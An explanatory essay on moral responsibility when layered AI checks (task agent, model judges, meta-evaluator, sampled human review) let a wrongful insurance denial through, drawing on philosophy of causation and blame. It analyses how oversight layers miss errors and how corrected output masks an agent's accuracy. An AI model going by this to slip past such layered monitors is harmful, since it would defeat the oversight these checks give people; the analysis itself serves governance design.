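# The problem of many hands in layered automated oversight pipelines

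## What is a layered oversight pipeline, and what is the problem of many hands?

A layered oversight pipeline is a sequence of checks on the work of an AI system. The system doing the work, called the task agent, makes a decision, such as whether to pay or deny an insurance claim. Other models, called judges, approve or reject the decision. Another model, the meta-evaluator, checks the judges' verdicts and can reopen a case. Finally, people read a fraction of the decisions that the pipeline releases, which is called sampled review. This arrangement is a compromise between having people read everything, which is impossible at high volume, and letting a model work alone without any check on its errors.

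The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. The idea comes from political philosophy, where Dennis Thompson set it out in 1980 in writing about government officials. The same problem is likely to arise in a layered pipeline, because many people build, configure and staff the checks. If a harmful decision gets past every check, most of those people will never have seen it, and the checkers themselves are mostly software.

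### What each layer sees and may do

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, describes the general pattern: one model proposes an answer, another evaluates it, tools supply evidence, and a supervising policy determines what may go ahead. His example is software delivery, where a generator writes code, an evaluator inspects it, testing and security tools report on it, and a gate controls what ships. Details vary between deployments, but in a pipeline that decides cases (claims, loans, benefit applications) the layers look roughly like this:

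| Layer | What it sees | What it may do | Who shapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task agent | The case file and the rules that apply | Decide the case and give reasons | The developer of the model; the prompt writer |
| Judges | The file, the decision and the stated reasons | Approve or reject | The prompt writer; the threshold setter, who fixes how many approvals are enough |
| Meta-evaluator | The judges' verdicts and reasons, usually with the file | Let the verdict stand or reopen the case | The prompt writer; the threshold setter, who fixes when a case reopens |
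| Sampled review | A fraction of released decisions, with whatever record the pipeline keeps | Reverse a decision, or escalate a pattern of errors to a manager | The reviewer; the threshold setter, who fixes the size of the sample |

The developer is often a different company from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on its own customers. The prompt writer, the threshold setter and the reviewer usually work for the deployer. If the prompt writer tells the judges to confirm that every denial cites a policy clause, they will let through a denial that cites the wrong clause. If the threshold setter replaces "any one rejection blocks the decision" with "two rejections out of three", a single rejection no longer blocks a decision. Only the reviewer sees individual cases, while the others shape thousands of decisions a day without seeing any of them.

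Layering also changes what the people in charge can observe. If a task agent is right with probability *s*, and the checkers catch and correct a fraction *c* of its errors, the released decisions are right with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*. Azevedo gives the example of an agent that is right two thirds of the time and a corrector that catches 70% of its errors. The output is then right about 90% of the time, and a manager who watches only the output will overestimate the agent's competence by 35%. Azevedo calls this effect masking and argues that an agent's authority should depend on its uncorrected record. The figures come from a mathematical model, not a deployed system, but the arithmetic holds wherever a checker corrects errors and nobody records the agent's accuracy before correction. This matters for responsibility because the person who decides how far to trust the task agent may,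 in good faith, be judging it by the corrected output.

### Documented systems

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline for medical safety questions, modeled on a clinical hierarchy. One module selects the expert agents a case needs (a nurse, a general physician, a cardiologist), and a router assigns each agent to one of three tiers. Every agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its written reasoning, and a yes-or-no flag for recommending escalation. One raised flag in a tier is enough to trigger escalation. In the version with dialogue between tiers, the tier above may accept the case or send it back down with feedback. A final decision agent then reads all the opinions, any consensus the tiers reached, and summaries of their discussions, and writes the assessment.

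The agents in this system call in a human clinician when certain conditions hold. Kim and colleagues found that these requests often came from agents with high confidence, and that requests made with confidence above 0.90 mostly concerned cases the system had rated as high or critical risk. Relying on requests limits what a clinician can answer for, because the clinician will not see a case that every agent wrongly rated as low risk. Under sampled review, a random sample might include that case. The researchers tested the system on five benchmarks and in a small study with clinicians, whose feedback raised its accuracy at medical triage from 40% to 60%. Because this is a research design, it is better evidence that people are building the architecture than of how the architecture behaves in a hospital.

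Insurers have gone further and run such systems on live claims. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. It uses seven agents. A planner starts the process, a cyber agent monitors data security, and others check the coverage, confirm that there was a weather event, look for fraud and calculate the payout. The seventh, an audit agent, reviews the process and summarises the other agents' decisions for a person, who decides whether to pay. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to this final human review. Maria Janssen, an executive at the company, says that "the ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional".

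Suncorp, an Australian insurer, plans to put human review at a different point. iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process* reports that the company was about to put five claims agents into production, with a central platform to monitor them, and wanted a "human gate" at which human review might be mandatory for any claim an agent would reject. Other insurance claims are processed without a human gate. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025.

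### An invented insurer

Suppose an insurer runs a pipeline with all the layers in the table. Its task agent decides 10,000 claims a day and wrongly denies 5% of them, or 500. Three judges examine each denial and vote, and the majority decides. Each judge misses 20% of the wrongful denials. The meta-evaluator misses half of the wrongful denials that reach it. People then review 2% of the decisions that the pipeline releases. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example ignores false alarms, in which a checker objects to a correct denial. The figures also don't specify whether the three judges tend to miss the same cases, and the results depend heavily on whether they do.

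One day the task agent misreads an exclusion in a home policy and wrongly refuses a claim for storm damage. The judges approve the refusal, the meta-evaluator lets the verdict stand, and the case is not in that day's 2% sample. The claimant cannot pay for the repairs and has to move out.

Several people had a part in this denial. An outside developer trained the model, and an analyst at the insurer wrote the judges' instructions. A manager chose the majority rule and the sampling rate, an executive approved the system, and a team of reviewers read the cases they were given. Nobody meant to deny this claim, and nobody at the insurer knew that the denial was wrong. At a company with a human gate like Suncorp's, one employee would at least have had the file open. Here the decision became final without anyone reading it, as happens with 98 of every 100 released decisions.

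### Thompson's problem and the responsibility gap

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observes that many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. Philosophers at the time focused on "dirty hands", the question of whether public office may require acts that would be wrong in private life. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, a reprint of the essay, complains that these discussions portray a solitary official who gathers the facts and carries out the decision alone. Real officials share the work, so it becomes "difficult even in principle" to say who is responsible for the result. Better record-keeping would help with the insurer's denial, but the difficulty in principle would remain, because even a complete record of who did what would leave open how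 much each act counts.

Thompson rejects the two usual answers. The hierarchical model assigns responsibility to whoever stands highest in the chain of authority, and the collective model assigns it to the group, or to everyone in it. He thinks that both distort the idea of responsibility, and that one can hold individuals personally responsible more often than either model suggests, on the ordinary tests of whether they caused the outcome and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. In Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, the argument reaches oil companies, banks and organisations in general, where "the profusion of agents obscures the location of agency". He sets out there what goes wrong on each side. Pursue only individuals, and the sanctions fall on people who could not have prevented the harm, or else somebody "takes responsibility" and suffers no consequence. If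 one pursues only the organisation, its members are all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. The invented insurer could go either way: it could dismiss a reviewer who never saw the file, or issue a corporate apology that leaves the manager's 2% exactly where it was. (Thompson's own remedy is to charge named overseers with the design of the organisation.)

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues later defined the problem of many hands as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that one may consider morally problematic. In a 2015 book by van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem arises when a collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but none of the individuals can. This is narrower than Thompson's statement, which describes a difficulty in identifying responsible people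 who may well exist. On the 2015 definition, if an inquiry found one person fairly to blame for the whole outcome, there was never a problem of many hands. Whether a gap is morally problematic depends on why one wants to distribute responsibility, for example to compensate the claimant, to prevent the next wrongful denial, or to blame people fairly.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that it matters that so many of the hands are now software. In a human organisation, the chain of command mitigates the problem because it determines who bears ultimate responsibility. AI agents have no such chain. The orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, has nominal authority but can see little of how the other agents reason, while each sub-agent controls its own step but lacks the wider context. *Uncovering the gap* (2025), by contrast, argues that the "responsibility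 gap", the worry that AI systems cause harms for which no one is responsible, is not a new kind of problem, because it reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the old question of whether a collective can be a responsible agent.

The deflationary reading seems more accurate for pipelines, though the other one has some merit. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that AI systems can have tasks and can cause things but cannot bear moral or legal duties. No legal system treats them as persons, and they do not act voluntarily, since they cannot choose to act otherwise. If that is right, an orchestrator's "authority" was never the kind that makes anyone answerable, so its absence creates no new gap in responsibility. The extra models do lengthen the causal chain between the people and the harm, but they add no one who could answer for it.

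### What "responsible" can mean

Much of the confusion about who is responsible arises because "responsible" has several meanings. Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish causal responsibility, role-responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a position), legal liability and moral responsibility.

Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to incur. Under the test that Porter and colleagues recommend, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Suppose that all three of the insurer's judges approved the wrongful denial. Without any one judge's mistake, the denial would still have passed by two votes to one, so no single mistake was necessary. But any two mistaken votes were enough for a majority, and each vote in such a pair was necessary to it, so all three judges count as causes. If one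 judge had objected and been outvoted, the manager's choice of a majority rule would have been a cause too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls assigning this kind of responsibility *attribution*, and warns that with several agents it may mean reconstructing the chain afterwards, sometimes when there is no single point of failure.

Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but it is doubtful that they are to blame. Whether the analyst who wrote the judges' instructions is in the same position depends on what the analyst had reason to expect. Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction, and the company itself can be liable because the law recognises institutions as persons.

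Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, draw a further line, between responsibility that looks backward and responsibility that looks forward. Backward-looking responsibility concerns something that one regards as having already happened, and it comes in several forms. To be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of blame, and on their view this requires some control over what happened. To be accountable is to owe an explanation, for which a reasonable suspicion of control is enough. If you slap someone in the middle of a conversation, they may fairly demand to know why, even if the answer turns out to be a seizure that clears you of blame. Liability, in their moral sense of the word, is an obligation to put things right, and philosophers disagree about whether it presupposes blame or whether having caused the harm can suffice. (Porter and colleagues use "accountability"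 differently, for liability to moral sanction. The sense of owing an explanation is the handier one for pipelines, because a claimant can demand an explanation before anybody knows which layer failed.)

Forward-looking responsibility is the obligation to see to it that something happens. Van de Poel and Sand adopt the political theorist Robert Goodin's account, in which this requires satisfying oneself that some process is at work that will bring the thing about, checking from time to time that the process still works, and changing or replacing it when it no longer seems likely to succeed. The insurer's manager could have such a responsibility for catching wrongful denials without ever reading a claim. A manager who measured the judges' miss rates every month and acted on the results may have done everything the role required, even if a wrongful denial still went out. Never checking those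 rates would be a failure in the role even if no harm resulted.

Who is responsible for a denial can therefore depend on which sense of "responsible" is meant. An insurer might owe the claimant the money even if nobody is to blame for the denial. The 2015 book distinguishes five meanings of responsibility and gives a version of the problem of many hands for each.

Janssen's sentence about the claims professional at Allianz is accurate as a statement about roles, since a person does make each payout decision. Whether that person would deserve the blame for a bad decision is a separate question, and the answer depends on what someone can detect in the audit agent's summary. If the sentence were about who owes the claimant money, it would name the wrong party, because the policy is a contract with the insurer.

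## When is one person responsible for a failure that many helped to cause?

Suppose for now that people do all the work at the invented insurer. A claims handler refuses the storm-damage claim, three checkers vote on the refusal, a supervisor can reopen the case, and an auditor reads 2% of outgoing decisions. All of them can think about what they are doing and offer excuses afterwards, so the ordinary tests of responsibility apply without any argument about whether they fit machines.

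### Thompson's criteria and the usual excuses

Thompson relies on two ordinary tests, a causal criterion (the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome) and a volitional one (the person did not act out of ignorance or under compulsion). The causal criterion is only a threshold. Meeting it makes someone a contributor, perhaps one of many, but doesn't make them the main cause or responsible for the whole outcome. Singling out one contributor requires a further judgement about what a person in that position should have done. Thompson's example is an oil company executive who contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig. If his failures were a dereliction of duty, one may still fairly cite him as one of the most important causes.

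People in organisations most often resist the causal criterion by saying "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This is often true, because people who hold the same job are interchangeable. If a panel of three checkers unanimously refuses a request, each can point out that the other two votes would have been enough. Thompson replies that the excuse works only by shifting responsibility onto the others, who can each shift it in the same way until nobody is left. He therefore relaxes the criterion so that an act can count as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it.

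Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. In Thompson's view, ignorance does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. The executive need not have foreseen what a particular subordinate would do. The insurer's supervisor could not have predicted that the handler would misread this exclusion on this day, but her excuse is weak if she knew that handlers earned bonuses for speed and that the exclusion was badly worded.

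"I had no choice" is rarely meant literally. Thompson takes it as a complaint about the range of options, like that of Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for choosing between them. The insurer's manager may have had the budget to review only 2% of decisions, and it would be unfair to blame the manager for not reviewing them all. But the same budget could have gone to refusals rather than payments, or to large claims rather than small ones. (An auditor with too many files and too little time has a better claim to the excuse.)

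Whether one can find a responsible individual also depends on how one describes the outcome. Thompson notes that there may be no individual without whom the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill would not have happened. The search is more likely to succeed if the outcome is the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well, because fewer people had the job of taking them. At the insurer, "the claimant had to move out" has many causes, including the storm, while "nobody compared the refusal with the current wording of the exclusion" has far fewer, and one of them may be a named person's omission. Thompson would also count patterns of decisions as outcomes to examine, so one can ask who let the same misreading go on for months.

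However, narrowing the description changes the question. The claimant is complaining about the lost home, and finding someone responsible for a skipped comparison doesn't settle how much of that loss the person should answer for. Thompson concedes that an organisation often does more harm than its members could reasonably answer for, even when all their faults are added up. The narrow description is still the better place to start, because it identifies something that somebody could have done differently.

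### Deciding votes and surplus votes

Thompson starts from the standard test of causation, the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose that each of the three checkers can veto a refusal, and that a single veto gets the claim paid. If the refusal goes out, the handler, the three checkers and the supervisor have all let it through, and any one of them could have stopped it, so all five are but-for causes. One contributor's being decisive does not make the others any less so, which is why "four other people approved it too" is no defence in a chain of vetoes.

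Under the insurer's actual rule, a majority decides, so after a 3–0 vote no single approval is a but-for cause, since the result would have been the same without it. Thompson's relaxed criterion was designed for cases where another act was sufficient by itself, such as two fatal gunshots. It fits this case awkwardly because no single vote is sufficient by itself.

The same difficulty arises in law. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, describes a 1904 New York case in which 26 mill owners discharged sewage into a creek and the stench made a downstream property useless. Each discharge was too small to have done the damage alone, and the damage would apparently have occurred even if any one of them had been removed. The court held that all the defendants together had caused the injury, though no single one had. Wright explains this with the NESS test ("necessary element of a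 sufficient set"), which rests on the same idea as the test that Porter and colleagues recommend.

The test starts with a set of things that actually happened and were jointly enough for the result. An act in that set was a cause if the rest would not have been enough without it. An irrelevant detail added to the set fails the test because the set is still enough when the detail is removed. All three approvals on the panel pass, since each belongs to a pair that was enough for a majority. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do once they are aware of it, though he is its leading advocate.

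The order of events can matter. If one fire burns a house down and a second fire arrives an hour later, Wright counts only the first as a cause, because the house was already gone when the second arrived. Similarly, if the insurer's system releases a refusal as soon as two checkers approve it, a third checker who approves it ten minutes later without opening the file has contributed nothing to it. She was just as careless as her colleagues, but the refusal had already been released. Beckers (2019), in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, discusses an assassin whose bullet reaches a man already dead, and treats him as not responsible for the death but blameworthy for the attempt. Something similar seems right for the third checker. The claimant has no complaint against her about this refusal, but her employer can complain that she approved it without opening the file.

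### Whether a person could have stayed out of it

It is easy to be a NESS cause of an outcome, so a theory of responsibility needs further conditions. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) require that a person chose autonomously, that the choice was a NESS cause of the outcome, and that the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Their main contribution is a precise account of "otherwise", which means avoiding being a cause of the outcome, even if the person could not have prevented it. For example, two snipers fire at the same moment and both hit their victim in the heart. Neither could have saved him, because the other was going to shoot regardless, but each meets the third condition because he could have avoided being a cause of the death by not firing.

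They measure this by an action's "avoidance potential", which is the number of combinations of other people's feasible actions in which the action would not be a cause of the outcome. A person is responsible if their action was a cause and some reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential.

Suppose that one of the insurer's checkers has two colleagues who could vote in any of four combinations. If she approves the refusal, her vote is a cause of its release in the three cases where at least one colleague also approves. She avoids causing it only where both colleagues reject it and the refusal fails, so approving has an avoidance potential of 1. If she votes to reject, she is never a cause of the refusal, even when the others outvote her, so rejecting has an avoidance potential of 4. She is therefore responsible for the refusal if she approves it, as long as rejecting was a reasonable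 thing to ask of her, and the same holds for both colleagues. "They would have approved it anyway" does not excuse her, because the question is whether she could have kept her own vote from being a cause.

In a later paper, Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, put the condition in terms of choosing a course that lowers the probability of being a cause. (The paper's main result, a theorem about when outcomes have nobody responsible for them, belongs to the next section.)

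This account depends heavily on what counts as a reasonable alternative. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by seriously risking his life had none. A checker could avoid contributing to a wrongful refusal by rejecting every refusal, but nobody could run an insurer that way. The hard case is the checker who read the file and sincerely thought the refusal correct. Braham and van Hees are reluctant to say that members of an expert committee should vote against their sincere beliefs, but they also note the philosopher Frank Hindriks's reply that we can hold people to account for errors of judgement. Braham and van Hees's formal theory leaves this question open, so whether the sincere checker is responsible depends on how carefully she formed her opinion, as in Thompson's distinction between innocent and negligent ignorance.

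Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, accepts the general approach but argues that it gives people the wrong aim. He thinks an agent should first minimise the probability that the harm happens, and only then, if possible, the probability of being one of its causes. These aims can conflict in any organisation with several layers. A checker who passes every difficult file to a less careful colleague lowers her own chance of causing a wrongful refusal but raises the claimant's chance of receiving one. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, read literally, this would count in her favour. Beckers's ordering seems right for a system that exists to protect claimants.

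### Degrees of responsibility and of blame

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) defines a degree of responsibility that distinguishes deciding votes from surplus votes. An act that helped cause an outcome has a degree of 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on that act. An act that was not a cause has a degree of 0. When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. At 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

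For the insurer's panel at 3–0, one colleague would have to switch before a given approval mattered, so *n* = 1 and each checker has a degree of 1/2. At 2–1, nothing else has to change, so both approvers have a degree of 1. The checker who objected has 0. The degrees add up to 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) cautions that the degree does not behave like a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1.

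The number gives odd results as a measure of fault. The panel did worse at 3–0 than at 2–1, yet each approver is rated half as responsible. Two checkers who approve the refusal unread each have a degree of 1, but this falls to 1/2 if the third was lazy too. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and possible alternative actions, both of which seem necessary for moral questions. Thompson bases degrees of responsibility on the volitional criterion, meaning how much a person knew and how free they were, which is a better guide to blame. The number is more useful to engineers, and Chockler and Halpern propose it as a measure of fault tolerance, because a system in which no component has a high degree of responsibility can survive the failure of any one of them. An insurer that adds checkers for this reason should expect it to become harder, by the same measure,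 to identify anyone whose vote made the difference.

They do account for knowledge through a separate quantity, the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility across the situations that the agent considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks his rifle is as likely as any other to hold the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

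The same calculation works for a checker who approved the refusal when she should have seen that it was wrong. Each of her two colleagues misses 20% of wrongful refusals. If they err independently and we ignore the supervisor, the chance that both approve is 0.04, which gives her a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and the chance that exactly one approves is 0.32, which gives her a degree of 1. In the remaining 64% of cases, they outvote her and no harm follows. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.04 × 1/2 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.34.

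That figure holds only if she should have known that the refusal was wrong. If nothing in the file could have told her, the calculation starts from different beliefs and the blame may fall to zero. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high given what the doctor should have known. A lawyer for the patient's family would argue for using the second set of beliefs, but the formula does not determine which set is right.

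### Designing for several responsible people

All these tests apply after a failure has happened. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) ask how to design a decision procedure so that someone is responsible for any harm that results. They count an agent as responsible if, at some point on the way to the harm, the agent had a strategy that would have averted it whatever anyone else did. A procedure ensures "peer *k*-oversight" if, for every harmful outcome it can reach, at least *k* agents are responsible in this sense.

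In their example, three factories must each dump their waste into one of two lakes: factory 1 into lake A or B, factory 2 into B or C, and factory 3 into A or C. The fish in a lake die if two factories dump there. When all three choose at once, no factory can guarantee that all the fish survive, because the other two might pick the same lake. So none of them is responsible for any fish that die.

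Suppose the factories choose in turn. If factory 1 dumps in lake A and factory 2 in lake B, factory 3 can still save all the fish by using lake C, and is responsible if it uses A. But if factory 1 uses A and factory 2 uses C, factory 3 will kill fish wherever it dumps. Factory 2 could not have guaranteed a good result either, since that depended on factory 3. Nobody is responsible, so the procedure has a responsibility gap. The gap closes if a single company controls factories 2 and 3, because it can then send their loads to the two lakes that factory 1 did not use.

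Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of control over a procedure achieves *k*-oversight, a division among only *k* agents achieves it too. The proof gives every decision point a number. The number is 0 once the harm has happened, it can fall by at most one at each step, and whoever is deciding can always keep it from falling. If the process starts at *k* or higher, harm can occur only if the number falls through *k*, *k* − 1 and so on down to 0. If one agent controls all the points numbered 1, another controls all those numbered 2, and so on up to *k*, then each of them could have prevented the harm by keeping the number from falling below their own level. Mohsen and Naumov also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. For the three factories, no division of control makes two agents responsible every time.

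At the insurer with human staff, the handler could have paid the claim and the supervisor could have reopened it. If reopening a case reliably leads to the right decision, both are responsible for every wrongful refusal that goes out, and the procedure ensures two-oversight. In the few cases that reach the auditor, the auditor is responsible too. No checker on the panel counts as responsible, since none can block a refusal that the other two approve. Mohsen and Naumov's formal model covers only decisions taken in turn, but they discuss a vote of exactly this form, in which three people unanimously condemn a cat. They agree that all three seem responsible, and suggest that a different concept, based on whether each person made their best effort, would capture this intuition.

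Taking the votes one after another doesn't help much. After one approval, the second checker cannot be sure of stopping the refusal, because the third may approve it, and after two approvals the matter is settled. Changing the rule would help. If a single rejection blocks a refusal, each of the three checkers has a veto, and the procedure goes from two-oversight to five-oversight without new staff. A threshold setter who switches from that rule to a majority reduces the number of responsible people by three, perhaps while thinking only about false alarms.

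The tests disagree about the panel in more than one place:

| Whose vote | But-for cause? | NESS cause? | Degree of responsibility | Could have blocked the refusal whatever the others did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each approver, when all three hold vetoes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Each approver in a 3–0 majority vote | No | Yes | 1/2 | No |
| Each approver in a 2–1 majority vote | Yes | Yes | 1 | No |
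| The dissenter in a 2–1 majority vote | No | No | 0 | No |

The 2–1 vote shows how demanding Mohsen and Naumov's definition is. Given how the others voted, either approver could have stopped the refusal by switching, but neither could have been sure of this beforehand, so neither is responsible under the definition. This strictness may be useful to a manager who wants to know in advance who will be able to prevent a failure. But the definition is much too strict as an account of blame, because it excuses everyone who approves a wrongful refusal as part of a majority.

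In another respect the definition is too broad, because it has no condition about knowledge. Factory 3 can see where the others have dumped their waste before it chooses, but the supervisor cannot see which refusals are wrong. She could avert all the wrongful ones only by reopening every refusal that reaches her, which would mean redoing the whole department's work. Under the definition, she is responsible even for a refusal that looked sound because someone had left the claimant's photographs out of the file.

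Timpe (2018) describes as widely accepted the idea that moral responsibility requires some knowledge or belief about what one is doing and what could result from it. How much it requires is disputed, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a debate largely about whether a person must have been aware of doing wrong to deserve blame. Braham and van Hees avoid the issue by assuming that everyone knows which outcomes follow from which combinations of actions, and they call this a first step. For the insurer, *k*-oversight is therefore best taken as a minimum requirement. It only makes sense to ask who should have stopped the harm if somebody had a move that could stop it, and one must then also ask what that person could have known.

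### Putting the models back

The causal tests work the same way when a task agent replaces the handler, judges replace the checkers and a meta-evaluator replaces the supervisor. Beckers goes further and applies a form of moral responsibility to AI systems themselves, treating them as in control of whatever they do when their programs run correctly. But he means something weaker than blameworthiness, a condition that comes before any judgement of blame, and he sets aside the wider question of who is accountable for introducing such systems. Thompson's volitional criterion still applies only to people, so it has to be applied to whoever configured, approved or relied on each layer.

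Philosophers who hold that blame requires voluntary wrongdoing have trouble explaining why people are to blame for harm they do out of culpable ignorance, such as a doctor who never read the warnings. *Involuntary Consent*, a thesis, describes their standard response, which is to trace the ignorance back to earlier acts and omissions that were voluntary and culpable. In an automated pipeline, nearly all the voluntary acts happen before it runs, so the inquiry likewise has to go back to when somebody wrote the instructions or set the threshold.

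One person may bear more responsibility for the judges' decision than any single judge does. Three human checkers would form separate opinions, but three model judges may all follow instructions written by one analyst. Suppose the instructions told them to confirm only that a refusal cites a policy clause, and that better instructions would have led at least two of them to reject this refusal. Each judge's approval still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but the analyst's choice of wording has a degree of 1, because changing it alone would have changed the result. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* gives a similar case, in which one voter controls eight votes out of eleven and another controls three. If all eleven go to the winner, the first voter has a degree of 1 and the second only 1/2. The analyst in effect controls the whole panel. Whether the analyst is also to blame depends on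 what anyone testing the instructions would have noticed. If the judges would have missed the error under any sensible wording, the wording was not a but-for cause.

The manager set both the majority rule and the sample size. If the judges voted 3–0, the majority rule made no difference to this refusal, which would have passed under the stricter rule too. The effect of the sample size is harder to assess, because doubling it to 4% would have doubled this claim's chance of reaching a reviewer, but nobody can say whether the claim would have been selected.

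To get around this difficulty, Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, replace the NESS test with the question of whether a choice raised the probability of the harm. People then cannot "dodge" responsibility by pointing out that their act may have made no difference. Someone who fires at a prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded bears full responsibility on their view, even if the chamber was empty. Counting every increase in probability as responsibility would be harsh on the manager, because any sample short of 100% leaves some risk and a reasonable budget cannot cover checking everything. But the probability test is a fairer way to assess a policy than asking about one claim at a time.

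Heitzig and Hiller also don't let people justify their actions by what they expect others to do, because others have free will. This would rule out a checker's excuse that she expected the supervisor to catch any mistakes. It applies less clearly to a manager who relies on a model, because the meta-evaluator has no free will and the insurer can measure the share of wrongful refusals it misses. A manager who knew from regular tests that it misses half of them, and set the other checks accordingly, was relying on evidence. One who never tested it and assumed it would catch nearly everything resembles Thompson's executive, who should have known that such mistakes were probable.

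The developer and the executive who approved the system come earlier still, and one's omission can prevent the other's from being a cause. Wright discusses a company that sold a prefabricated fireplace with inadequate instructions to a carpenter, who installed it badly without ever looking at them. The court held that the company's failure was not a cause of the harm. Wright agrees, because the quality of instructions matters only if somebody tries to use them. Suppose that the developer's documentation failed to warn that the model misreads exclusions of this type, and that the executive approved the system without anybody at the insurer opening the documentation. By Wright's reasoning, the cause of this refusal is the failure to read the documentation, not the missing warning, though the developer may still have done wrong. The legal scholar David Fischer, whom Wright is answering, thinks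 instead that courts in such cases are really making a policy decision.

The reviewers never received the file. In a loose sense, their not reading it was a cause, since they would probably have noticed the error. Braham and van Hees mention a similar puzzle. A man promises to water his neighbour's plant, forgets, and the plant dies. It would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, but nobody counts her omission. They answer that an analysis of responsibility starts from a prior judgement about whose conduct is relevant, and that this judgement rests partly on moral expectations and needs its own justification. The insurer expected its reviewers to read the cases it gave them, so they are not responsible for the refusal of this claim unless they could see that something was wrong with how the cases were selected.

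Under these criteria, then, many of the people behind an automated refusal can be responsible, but it is also possible that none of them is. The analyst may have tested the instructions on a thousand old claims without coming across this exclusion. The manager may have measured the miss rates every month and spent the whole budget sensibly, and the executive may have read the documentation and found nothing alarming. All three would still have helped cause the refusal, without being negligent.

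## Can a failure be no individual's responsibility, and does the organisation then bear it?

If the analyst, the manager and the executive all did their jobs properly and the claimant still had to move out, nobody may be to blame. Philosophers call an outcome of several people's actions a responsibility void when none of those people is responsible for it. The example they have debated most arises from the way a committee adds up its votes, without any software or carelessness.

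### A refusal that no checker supported

Suppose again that people do all the work at the insurer, but that the three checkers now vote separately on three questions about the storm-damage claim instead of voting on the refusal as a whole. The insurer refuses the claim if each question gets a majority of yes votes.

| | Is this the excluded kind of damage? | Was the exclusion in force that day? | Had the insurer told the claimant about it? | Should the insurer refuse the claim? |
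|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checker 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Checker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but the rule produces a refusal |

Each of the three checkers would pay the claim, because each finds one condition for refusal unmet. They disagree about which one, so all three conditions pass by two votes to one and the refusal goes out.

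Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) gives the example of a court that finds a defendant liable for breach of contract although none of its three members thinks he is liable. Letting the majority settle the insurer's last column too wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the insurer would then pay the claim while officially holding that every ground for refusing it was met. List points out that a democratic group cannot always follow the majority on each of several connected questions and keep its views consistent.

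The philosopher Philip Pettit concludes that a firm can be responsible for a decision when none of its members is. In his example, which Da Silva (2024) retells in *Responsibility Gaps*, a three-member committee at an employee-owned firm imposes a pay cut to fund safety measures, although each member voted against at least one of the conditions for it. An employee who feels wronged has no one on the committee to blame, because each member can show that their own votes amounted to opposing the cut.

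Braham and van Hees reply that the members could have avoided contributing to the outcome. Checker 1 could have saved the claim by changing either of her yes answers to a no, since each question passed by a single vote, and she is responsible for not doing so. A void appears only if one assumes that it would have been wrong for her to vote against her own findings. Braham and van Hees call this a normative void, because a moral rule creates it, and they think strategic voting is often permissible.

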